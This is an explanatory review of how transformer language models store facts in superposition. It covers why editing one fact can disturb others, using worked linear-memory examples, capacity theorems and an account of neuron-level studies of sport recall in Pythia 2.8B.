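# Superposition and entanglement of facts in transformer language models

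## What it means for facts to be stored together

Large language models store many facts in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In this field, a fact is a subject, a relation and an object that a model completes correctly. For example, after the words "Paris is in the country of", the model continues with "France". A model stores far more facts than any of its layers has dimensions, so it cannot give every fact a direction at right angles to all the others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. They have also found that changing one fact in a model often changes others, which then count as entangled. Superposition may sometimes cause these unintended changes, but the model may also have learned that two facts belong together, or the editing tools may be too imprecise.

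### One prompt, from tokens to answer

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Suppose that each of the six words in "Paris is in the country of" is one token. The model then carries six vectors up through its layers, and every layer adds something to each of them. The running sum at a position is the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write one step of it as

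x(new) = x(old) + a + m,

where a comes from attention and m from the MLP layer. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions, and each position can draw only on itself and on earlier ones. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final word, "of", into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If "France" comes out highest, the model has recalled the fact.

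To find out where "France" comes from, Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 such prompts that the model already completed correctly and switched off parts of the computation. They used GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both old and small by present standards. In both models, the early MLP layers fill the vector at the subject's last token with words related to the subject. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers of GPT-2 to zero reduced the share of subject-related words among the vector's top candidates by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Information about the relation, here "is in the country of", reaches the final position next. Attention in the upper layers then carries the wanted attribute from the subject to the final position. Blocking this last step reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

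The vector at "Paris" cannot depend on words that come after it, so the model gathers the city's country, language and landmarks before the prompt specifies which are needed. A single vector therefore holds several attributes of one subject, whether or not the model is short of space.

### MLP layers as stores of keys and values

Many researchers think that the MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge; Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, take this as established. The usual picture of how they hold it comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out small constant terms, an MLP layer computes

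FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V.

The layer compares its input x with each row of the matrix K. The function f then turns each comparison into a coefficient. This function is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of the rows of V, each multiplied by its coefficient. This resembles a lookup in which the rows of K act as keys that match certain inputs and the rows of V are the values returned. The idea predates 2020. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) recounts that the designers of the transformer pointed out the resemblance in 2017 and that further work followed in 2019.

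Geva and colleagues examined the contents of these memories by sampling 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asking graduate students to read the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as texts about television shows. But the layers blended many values instead of keeping one item per slot. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in the sum.

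For this reason, work on changing facts uses "key" and "value" differently. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) considers only the layer's second matrix, W, following Kevin Meng and colleagues, who developed the editing method ROME. The key, k, is the whole pattern of activations that a subject produces inside the layer, and the value, v, is the vector that the layer outputs in response, so that Wk = v. Kohonen and Anderson described memories of this type in 1972. Both terms have this meaning from here on. A knowledge edit is a direct change to a model's weights meant to replace one fact. For instance, ROME alters W so that the key for Paris returns a value leading to "Italy".

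This account is incomplete. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J, attention weights also encoded the link between subject and attribute in 30% to 39% of the cases where attention extracted the answer. The same paper cites a finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that an edit can succeed in a different part of the model from where the fact appears to be stored. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

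### Superposition, interference and entanglement

A space with m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Superposition means storing more features or facts than there are dimensions, along directions that cannot all be at right angles. (A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".) Superposition is useful when few of the stored items are active at once, because inactive items don't interfere with the active ones.

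The cost is interference, the part of one fact's readout that comes from other stored facts. Suppose that a matrix stores N facts by adding up one product vᵢkᵢᵀ per fact, with keys of length one. Presenting the key for Paris, k₁, then gives

Wk₁ = v₁ + Σ (kᵢ · k₁) vᵢ, summing over all the other facts i.

The term v₁ is the signal. Every other fact contributes its own value in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key for Paris, and contributes nothing if the two keys are perpendicular.

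Facts stored in overlapping directions can still be read correctly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Activating one and reading along all three gives 1, −½ and −½, because each direction overlaps with the other two. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves exactly the right result. If all three are equally active, however, they cancel to zero, and no reading method can distinguish this state from one where nothing is active. In a language model, a little interference also rarely changes the answer, because the answer is whichever token scores highest. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a memory built from random, overlapping vectors can answer every stored query correctly, up to a limit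 that grows roughly with its number of parameters.

Single neurons are also weak evidence of overlap. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may be a sign of superposition, but Shi and colleagues show that such neurons can arise without it. If two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions stay perpendicular. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give better evidence from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found early layers that represent a compound such as "social security" through a combination of neurons, each of which also responds to many unrelated phrases.

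Two facts are entangled, relative to a given intervention, if changing one changes the model's behaviour on the other, either its answer or its confidence. The same two facts may change together under one edit and separately under another. Whether they count as entangled can also depend on whether an experimenter measures answers or confidence, because an edit can lower the probability of "basketball" as an athlete's sport and still leave it the top answer.

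Entanglement can occur without crowding. A model with dimensions to spare might work out the currency used in Paris by first retrieving the country and then retrieving that country's currency. Editing the model to place Paris in Japan would then also change the currency to the yen, even if every vector in the model were perpendicular to every other.

### Three kinds of entangled pair

When an edit changes one fact in a model, such as moving Paris to Italy, any resulting change in other facts is a ripple effect, whether or not it follows logically from the edit. Whether a ripple effect is a fault depends on how the changed fact is related to the edited one.

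The city's country and its language are attributes of one entity. Editing the country does not settle what should happen to the language, since a city can change countries and keep its language, so a test that expects "French" and a test that expects "Italian" would give the same model opposite grades. Models handle such attributes jointly. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in Pythia 2.8B that extracts a country together with associated facts such as its currency and cities. An intervention on that head could disturb all of them at once.

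Logic or geography can also link facts about different entities. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so if a model now places Paris in Italy, it should place the tower in Italy too. A model that still places the tower in France contradicts itself, and here the fault would be the missing ripple effect.

The country Paris is in has no meaningful connection to the sport Kobe Bryant played. If editing the fact about Paris shifts the model's answer about Bryant, the edit has damaged an unrelated fact.

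### Three explanations and what each predicts

The capacity explanation holds that facts interfere with each other because too many share too few dimensions. It predicts that interference falls as models get wider, and that it affects even unrelated facts, since keys can overlap by chance whatever their meaning. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) shows that when many more vectors than dimensions share a space, the squared overlap between them shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. A typical overlap is about 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and 0.016 at 4,000. Four families of open language models matched this pattern, but the toy model behind the theory omits the transformer layers, including the MLP layers, so the theory doesn't directly cover stored facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) extends the idea to facts with a model in which recall succeeds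 once a fact's signal rises above the interference. The paper describes this model as inspired by superposition, and the data fit it but don't rule out other models.

The prediction about width also assumes that the number of stored facts stays the same, which few comparisons between real models can guarantee. Every stored fact adds its own small overlap to the sum, so a model that is twice as wide but has learned twice as many facts may gain nothing.

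Hu and colleagues connect the capacity explanation to editing most directly. They show that, under ROME and related methods, editing one fact disturbs another fact's value unless the two facts' keys are perpendicular after a rescaling. They also report that keys are closer to perpendicular in larger models. The models they tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, are all small or older ones. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, but they derive this disturbance for only one family of edits, and a different edit to the same weights could affect other facts differently.

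The structure explanation holds that facts disturb each other because the model represents real relations among them. The disturbance should then follow those relations and persist with better tools, since no tool can remove a link the model relies on without changing how the model works. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unrelated features that share dimensions from features that overlap because they are related. A network may reuse the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra because the two rarely appear in one text, and separating them would lose nothing. It may also place the days of the week in a common space because their order matters, and that overlap carries information. In the paper's illustration, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane while heads and tails lie on an axis perpendicular to it, so the features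 overlap within each game but not between games.

Crowding and structure can also act together, which makes their effects harder to tell apart. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages of Wikipedia. Words that often appear together ended up with overlapping directions, and this overlap helped the networks reconstruct the records. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Since meaningful overlap can also fade with width, a disturbance that shrinks in wider models does not prove the capacity explanation, and which facts are disturbed is better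 evidence.

Under the method explanation, facts are separable but the tools for editing or separating them are too crude. If so, a better tool should cause less disturbance in the same model. Shi and colleagues give a small example involving reading, in which two rarely active features are stored in opposite directions along one dimension. The best linear readout explains only half of the variation in each feature, but a readout with a ReLU recovers both from the same stored vector, almost perfectly as they become rarer. When a tool fails to change a city's country without also changing its language and continent, the cause may likewise be the tool. The method explanation is therefore difficult to refute, because someone can always propose a better tool.

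Each of the three explanations may apply to different pairs of facts. An edit that moves Paris to Italy might change the city's language because the model derives language from country, and weaken the model's association of Bryant with basketball because two keys overlap. It might leave the Eiffel Tower in France because the edit reached only the key for Paris. An average over all these facts would hide the differences, so the evidence is most useful when researchers report each kind of pair separately. It also helps when they vary either the width or the tool while holding the other fixed.

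## A small memory that holds more facts than it has dimensions

A memory that holds three facts in two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. It recalls all three facts correctly despite their interference, yet an edit to one of them changes the scores of the other two. The design is the linear associative memory, the sum of products from the previous section, here with three facts:

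W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ.

We recall a fact by multiplying W by the fact's key, then scoring each candidate value by its dot product with the result. The value with the highest score is the answer.

### Three facts in a plane

Suppose the memory stores that Paris is in France, Tokyo is in Japan and Cairo is in Egypt. The three keys are arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (−½, √3/2), k₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

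Any two of them have a dot product of −½. The values v₁, v₂ and v₃ for France, Japan and Egypt also have length one, but they are perpendicular to each other, so all the interference comes from the keys. A fourth perpendicular value, v₄, stands for Italy, and no fact uses it yet. Multiplying W by the key for Paris gives

Wk₁ = v₁ − ½v₂ − ½v₃.

France scores 1, Japan and Egypt score −½, and Italy scores 0, so the memory answers correctly. Tokyo and Cairo work the same way.

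No arrangement of three keys in a plane interferes less on average than keys 120 degrees apart. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) proves that when n keys of length one share d dimensions and the values are perpendicular, the average squared interference is at least n/d − 1. For three keys in two dimensions this limit is ½, and the keys at 120 degrees meet it because (−½)² + (−½)² = ½.

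### Moving Paris to Italy

The smallest change to W that makes it return exactly v₄ for Paris is

W′ = W + (v₄ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ.

The term in brackets is the correction for Paris, and the factor k₁ᵀ determines how much of it each key receives. The key for Paris receives all of it, and the other two keys each receive −½ of it because their overlap with k₁ is −½.

| Key | France | Japan | Egypt | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
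| Paris, before | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tokyo, before | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Cairo, before | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris, after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo, after | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Cairo, after | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

Tokyo's score for Japan falls from 1 to 0.75, but Japan is still its highest-scoring answer. The edit changes only the answer for Paris, though the scores show that all three facts are entangled. How far Tokyo's score falls also depends on the new value. If the edit moves Paris to Japan instead, Tokyo's score for Japan falls to 0.25, even though Japan is the value the memory already holds for Tokyo.

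Subtracting the original product v₁k₁ᵀ and adding v₄k₁ᵀ does less harm. This edit also makes Italy the top answer for Paris, but it leaves Tokyo's score for Japan at 1. Tokyo's scores change only for France and Italy. This agrees with Abdulla and colleagues, who show that deleting one product shifts every other readout only along the deleted value, in proportion to the overlap between the keys.

But this edit requires a record of the separate products. Training leaves only the finished matrix, so an editor of a language model can compute Wk₁ but cannot tell which part of it came from the fact about Paris. The first edit therefore removes everything in Wk₁, including the traces of Japan and Egypt, and Tokyo loses its 0.25 because those traces are removed.

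### Independent keys and perpendicular keys

Could a cleverer edit move Paris and leave the readouts for Tokyo and Cairo exactly as they were? In this memory, no linear edit can. Any such edit adds some matrix D to W. To leave Tokyo and Cairo alone, D must satisfy Dk₂ = 0 and Dk₃ = 0. But the three keys add up to zero, so k₁ = −(k₂ + k₃), and therefore

Dk₁ = −(Dk₂ + Dk₃) = 0.

Paris doesn't change either. The obstacle is that the keys are linearly dependent, meaning one is a weighted sum of the others.

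A third dimension removes this obstacle, even if the keys still overlap. Take

k₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, k₂ = (1, 0, 1)/√2, k₃ = (0, 1, 1)/√2.

Any two of these keys have a dot product of ½, which is as large an overlap as before with the opposite sign. The edit with k₁ᵀ again lowers Tokyo's score for Japan to 0.75. This time, however, there is a vector u = (1, 1, −1)/√2 whose dot product is 1 with k₁ and 0 with k₂ and k₃. Replacing k₁ᵀ with uᵀ gives

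W′ = W + (v₄ − Wk₁)uᵀ,

which moves Paris to Italy and leaves the other two readouts exactly as they were. The facts were separable all along and the first edit was too crude, as the method explanation holds.

A linear edit can change one fact alone if and only if that fact's key is linearly independent of the other keys, meaning it is not a weighted sum of them. Perpendicular keys meet this condition, but so do many overlapping ones.

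Overlap between keys still causes a problem because it makes u longer. Here u is about 1.22 times as long as k₁, and it would grow without limit as the keys came closer to being linearly dependent. A long u still protects the stored keys, but it magnifies the effect on nearby inputs, such as the slightly different key that another wording of the Tokyo fact might produce.

### How many facts fit

With one-hot keys, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, a memory can hold only d facts, because only d such keys exist. Nichani and colleagues prove a much higher limit for random keys and values, about d² facts up to logarithmic factors, and the plain sum of products reaches it. They also show that any memory needs roughly N log M bits to store N random facts with M possible answers, so the linear memory is close to the best possible.

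Their theorem assumes that no two keys share a value, and they note that without this assumption the capacity of a linear memory may be as low as d. Facts about which country a city is in violate this assumption, since Paris and Lyon are both in France.

Two groups working in parallel have since found the exact threshold. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, and Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, both arrived at

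d² = 2n ln n,

where n is the number of facts and ln is the natural logarithm. Both groups first offered it as a conjecture, and Barnfield and colleagues proved it in a revision dated August 2026. If d² exceeds 2n ln n by any fixed percentage, some matrix almost certainly ranks the right value first for every key. If d² falls short by a fixed percentage, almost certainly no matrix does.

The formula comes from comparing the right value's score, which is about 1, with the largest wrong score. Each wrong value gets a random score from interference, with a typical size of √n/d. The logarithm appears because the right value must outscore every wrong one, and the largest of n such random scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size. The right value stops scoring highest when the largest wrong score reaches 1, which happens when √(2n ln n)/d = 1.

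The proof assumes that the keys and values are independent Gaussian vectors with no preferred direction, that each key has its own value, and that n and d grow without limit. The matrix can be any matrix, including one chosen with full knowledge of the facts.

For d = 1,000, the formula gives n ln n = 500,000, so n is about 46,500. A memory of fixed size doesn't meet the last condition, so this figure is only a first approximation. It is probably too low, since finite memories held more than the formula predicts in both groups' experiments. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that replaces 2 ln n with 2 ln n − 3 ln ln n. If the smaller terms they leave unspecified are negligible, this raises the estimate for d = 1,000 to about 67,000.

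The plain sum of products does worse, because it needs d² to exceed 8n ln n. At d = 1,000 that allows about 13,200 facts. Its score for the right value varies from fact to fact, so as facts are added, a few fail long before the typical one does. Barnfield and colleagues repair these failures by using a small reserved block of dimensions to raise the scores of only the weak facts. Giorlandino and colleagues find that the best matrices keep nearly all the right scores just above the strongest competitor. Two matrices of the same size can therefore differ several-fold in how many facts they recall, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how much facts disturb each other.

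These results set different limits for recall and for clean editing. A space with 1,000 dimensions holds at most 1,000 linearly independent keys. Once a memory holds more random keys than that, each key is a weighted sum of the others, so no linear edit can change the readout of one fact without changing the readout of at least one other. These side effects may be slight, since random keys of this width barely overlap. Recall stays correct for every fact even with tens of thousands more keys.

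The theorems also prove only that a good matrix exists, and training may not find it. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes three steps of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, in a one-layer transformer that must pick out one informative token from a sequence and recall its label. With fewer dimensions, the model stores more facts per parameter, but the facts are harder to learn. When sequences are short, it can reach the best possible capacity with close to the minimum amount of data. Long sequences require either more dimensions or more training examples.

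### The toy model of superposition

Interpretability researchers know this geometry mainly from the toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Their model stores features instead of facts. It receives a list of feature values f, compresses the list into fewer dimensions with a matrix E, and tries to rebuild it as

ReLU(EᵀEf + b),

where b holds one learned constant per feature. Each column of E is the direction of one feature. When few features are active at once, the model puts them in superposition and arranges their directions in regular shapes, such as opposite pairs and triangles. A triangle of features is the same arrangement as the three keys at 120 degrees.

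The 2022 work also introduced a measure of how much of a dimension each feature occupies, which Ivanov and colleagues analyse further. For directions of length one, this measure is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared dot products with all features, including itself. Each direction in the triangle occupies 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension, so the three together occupy exactly the two dimensions of the plane. Each direction in an opposite pair occupies ½.

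Elhage and colleagues mostly studied unrelated features, although they also examined correlated pairs. Their work led to the standard picture of interference as noise. A network reduces this noise by spreading its features apart, then filters out what remains with the ReLU and the constants in b.

### When interference helps

In March 2026, Prieto and colleagues argued that this picture is incomplete for realistic data, where features tend to occur together. In the smallest case, two words always appear together, and the network stores both along a single dimension with weight 1/√2. Each rebuilt value is half of its own input plus half of the other word's input. When both words are present, each value comes out as ½ + ½ = 1, which is correct even though half of it is interference from the other word. If one word appears without the other, both values come out as ½, so the arrangement works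 only while the correlation holds.

The word "Beatles" shows the same effect in their Wikipedia networks. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, where related words such as the band members' surnames often appear, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present. The surrounding words improved the word's reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. The ReLU still helped by suppressing false readings of "Beatles" in passages that had the related words but not the name.

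Weight decay favours this arrangement because it uses smaller weights. If each of 10,000 words has its own direction of length one, the total squared weight is about 10,000. In a linear network that uses only the main correlations in the data, the total can equal the number of dimensions, for instance 200.

The arrangement changes as the network gets more dimensions. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, the network placed the features on a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it grouped them into pairs with opposite directions, and with twelve it made all the directions perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a full mathematical account of when each arrangement occurs.

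Their networks rebuild lists of words rather than recall facts, but something similar happens in the linear memory. Suppose the memory stores only two facts, that Paris is in France and that Lyon is in France, and the two cities' keys have an overlap of ½. Each city's key then retrieves its own value plus half of the other city's. Both values are France, so France scores 1.5 instead of 1.

The same overlap makes a simple edit more harmful. Moving Paris to Italy with the k₁ᵀ edit cuts Lyon's score for France from 1.5 to 0.75 and raises its score for Italy from 0 to 0.5. France still scores highest for Lyon, but its lead over Italy shrinks from 1.5 to 0.25. A clean edit exists here too, because the two keys don't lie along the same line and are therefore linearly independent.

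### Where real models depart from the theorems

The keys in a language model are correlated, not random. A model that has learned to treat Paris and Lyon alike will probably produce similar activations for them. Abdulla and colleagues point out that correlated keys let a memory recognise a paraphrase but are also the source of interference.

To measure how much clustering increases interference, they built artificial keys with 1,024 dimensions. Each key combined a direction common to all keys, one of 64 topic directions and a random remainder. With 4,096 facts, the average squared interference rose from 4.0 for purely random keys to 17.3 for the clustered ones. The right value still ranked first for 99.5% of the facts, because the interference was spread over many values and rarely concentrated on a single wrong one.

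They then deleted single facts from memories that held 1,024. The median change in another fact's readout was 1.5% with random keys and 1.8% with clustered ones. The readout of the fact whose key was most similar to the deleted fact's key changed by an average of 7.6% with random keys and 16.1% with clustered ones. No answer changed in either case.

This result makes it harder to tell the capacity and structure explanations apart. If related subjects have similar keys, an edit will disturb related facts most, even in a memory that is just a sum of separate products. Greater damage to related facts is therefore not enough to show that the model computes one fact from another.

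Correlation doesn't always reduce the number of facts the best matrix can hold. Giorlandino and colleagues note that the threshold stays the same when Gaussian keys vary more in some directions than in others, as long as they vary in every direction, because a suitable matrix can undo the unevenness. They still assume that each key is drawn independently, so their argument doesn't cover clusters of keys, such as those for the cities of one country.

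The readout in real models is also not linear, because each MLP layer contains a nonlinear function and further layers follow it. Nichani and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with m hidden neurons can store about m × d facts, again up to logarithmic factors. Since m is usually about four times d in a transformer, an MLP layer can hold more facts than a single d-by-d matrix can. The keys of the layer's second matrix also have m dimensions, so more of them can be linearly independent.

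A nonlinear edit can even do what was impossible in the plane. Take the original three keys at 120 degrees and leave W as it is, but add to its output

(v₄ − Wk₁) · ReLU(k₁ · x),

where x is the key presented to the memory. For Paris the ReLU returns 1, so the answer becomes Italy. For Tokyo and Cairo the dot product is −½, which the ReLU turns into 0, and their readouts don't change at all. One extra neuron has separated three facts that no linear edit could. It works this neatly because the other two keys overlap negatively with k₁. With many keys, some would overlap positively, and the neuron would need a threshold high enough to ignore them but low enough to still respond to other wordings of the fact about Paris.

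## How Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays

Unlike the memories in the previous section, a trained model comes with no list of its keys and values, so researchers must work out from its weights and activations how it stores a fact. The most direct attempt to do this for facts in superposition is *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts that Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2023. They tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They isolated the layers that look up the sport but could not explain how the neurons in those layers do it.

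### Isolating the lookup

Pythia 2.8B is an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers, small by present standards. The Google DeepMind team chose it because it was the smallest model that could name the sport of many athletes. Each prompt had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and followed one worked example about golf. The example improved the model's answers without favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports in the study. The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They set this threshold to limit the number of lucky guesses, since a model guessing among three sports is right a third of the time, but some still pass the filter.

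The team then removed parts of the computation one after another and measured how often the model still gave the right sport. The results matched the route from subject to answer that Geva and colleagues had found earlier that year. Counting layers from 0, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear readout can recover the sport. Attention heads in later layers, especially one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

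Much of the model was unnecessary for this task. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout built from that one head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Removing the text before the name made little difference, as did removing attention from layer 2 onwards. For athletes whose names have two tokens, the team could also replace the first two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

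This left five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. The team tested this extracted part on athletes whose sport the full model named correctly, and it gave the right sport for 86% of them. The simplifications therefore made the answer wrong for roughly one athlete in seven.

### Why a name needs an AND

The model should answer "basketball" for Michael Jordan and for Tim Duncan, but it has no reason to do so for Michael Duncan. No linear readout of the summed name vectors can manage this in general. Such a readout gives each part of a name its own number and adds the two, so

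score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan).

Both sides add up the same four numbers. If both scores on the left are above zero, at least one score on the right must be too. In the terms of the previous section, the keys for these four names are linearly dependent, so a linear memory cannot set their values independently. Extra dimensions don't remove the dependence, because it comes from adding the name parts.

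The lookup therefore needs an AND, an operation that responds only when both parts of the name are present. A single neuron can compute one:

ReLU(m + j − 1),

where m is 1 if the first name is Michael, j is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and both are otherwise 0. The neuron outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. But one neuron per athlete would leave no room for superposition, and a neuron that serves several athletes runs into the equation above. If it responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call this the parallelogram constraint and use it to explain why a language model adds two numbers in several steps.

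### Neurons that recognise pairs of words

Detokenization is the step that combines separate tokens into a single concept. The DeepMind team expected it to involve superposition partly because of the "social security" result from Gurnee and colleagues, who had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect 21 two-word phrases. Each probe could use only a few neurons. Many single neurons looked like almost perfect detectors of one phrase until the researchers tested them on more text.

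Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the text. All three neurons respond to this phrase but have few others in common, so their activations rarely add up for anything else. Interference also stays low because only one two-word phrase can end at each token. The weights also suggested superposition, since neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers tended to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, as an idealised model of superposition predicts.

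However, a feature that takes several neurons to read is not always in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, one for each property. They found neurons that responded to athletes in particular sports, but most also responded to other words related to the sport. The supposed hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

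### Testing single-step detokenization

The Google DeepMind team first tested the hypothesis that many neurons in layers 2 to 6 each compute an AND on the raw name tokens and write out every fact the model stores about the athlete. The neurons would work in parallel, without using each other's results. The team deliberately stated the hypothesis in this strong form so that experiments could refute it.

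If the neurons work in parallel, cutting the connections between the five MLP layers should not hurt performance. To test this, the team replaced each layer's output to each later layer with its average over athletes. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the cut connection started at layer 2. This doesn't rule out parallel computation, since layer 2 might only make some fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, that later layers adapted to during training.

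The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete. The researchers collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his team, his shirt number and the state where he went to college. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and recorded how much the probability of each answer changed. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The neurons' effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

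This second result is directly relevant to entanglement because most of these nine facts about one person did not change together under interventions on single neurons. However, the evidence covers only one athlete, and other parts of a model sometimes compensate when one neuron fails, which would make the pattern less clear.

The last test concerned where the AND takes place. For each neuron that directly affects the readout, the team calculated

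A(Michael Jordan) − A(Keith Jordan) − A(Michael Smith) + A(Keith Smith),

where A is the neuron's activation and Keith and Smith stand for averages over other names. The result is 0 if the neuron simply adds up its responses to the two name parts, and 1 if it computes a perfect AND. The neuron's own activation function accounted for only about 23% of the total in the median case. Most of the AND was already present in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have computed it. The team warned against relying too heavily on such a complicated measure, but all three tests went against the hypothesis.

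### The baseball neuron

One neuron in layer 5 was more active for a baseball player than for an athlete from another sport in 89.3% of randomly chosen pairs. Fixing this neuron at its average activation raised the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

Part of this neuron's role is to amplify information about baseball that earlier layers have already produced. After the team removed the directions in its input that were most clearly tied to this role, the neuron still distinguished baseball players with a score of 83%. On other text, it responded to "External" in the heading "External Links", so it probably does more than represent baseball. Evidently, a computation spread over many neurons can still include a few whose role people can partly identify.

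### Testing hash and lookup

The second hypothesis is that the model first hashes each name and then looks up the sport. A hash function turns each input into a code that looks random, so similar inputs get unrelated codes. The early MLP layers might do this with names, giving Michael Jordan and Michael Smith nearly perpendicular vectors even though they share a first name. Later layers could then work like the associative memory of the previous section, with these vectors as keys and the sports as values. The hashing would remove the linear dependence that makes Michael Duncan a problem.

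Pure hashing would not use any facts stored in the model, so no probe should be able to read the sport before the lookup stage. After each layer, the team trained a probe on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5 that came partly from the baseball neuron. Pure hashing should also process real athletes' names and invented combinations of those names in the same way, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for the real ones. Both results contradict the strong form of the hashing hypothesis.

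The evidence was stronger for a third prediction, that if early layers hash the names, their outputs should violate the equation for the four swapped names. Most of the MLP layers went 60% to 70% of the way to destroying this additive structure. In the residual stream, which still carries the original sum, the figure rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

The team also described a misleading test. They removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by the vectors of the other 1,500 or so athletes, then fed what was left to the baseball neuron. The neuron still scored about 60%, where chance is 50%. If every baseball player's vector contains the same "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the removal can leave part of that direction behind, so the score doesn't show that the neuron uses information unique to each athlete.

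The team concluded that the early layers may do some hashing while already carrying information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. They admit that this weaker hypothesis is extremely hard to refute.

### Can a lookup have no steps to name?

After these failures, the Google DeepMind team argued that there may be little to find. They distinguished microfeatures, which describe one example or a small cluster ("this is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("the first name is George"). In a task of pure memorisation, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to predict the answer, because a model with such a feature could generalise to new examples instead of only memorising.

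Any intermediate step in such a lookup is therefore either irrelevant to the answer or an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures. For example, a neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other numbers for other athletes. Listing its output for every athlete describes the neuron exactly, and a sum of such lists describes the whole network. According to the argument, there is no shorter description in terms of meaningful steps.

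The conclusion depends on how close a task is to pure memorisation, and the team concedes that many factual tasks also have rules of thumb. For example, most English nouns add an "s" in the plural, but a model must memorise "children". Some athletes' surnames alone hint at their sport, though the model did far better than the team thought such hints would allow.

Correlated facts are another exception, and they matter more for entanglement. The team describes a set of coloured points where nearly all the blue ones are circles and nearly all the red ones are crosses. No rule predicts a point's colour or shape from its position, yet a network can memorise the two properties together more efficiently than separately. A city's country and language are similarly correlated, so a model might save space by storing them together. Both capacity and structure would then contribute to their entanglement.

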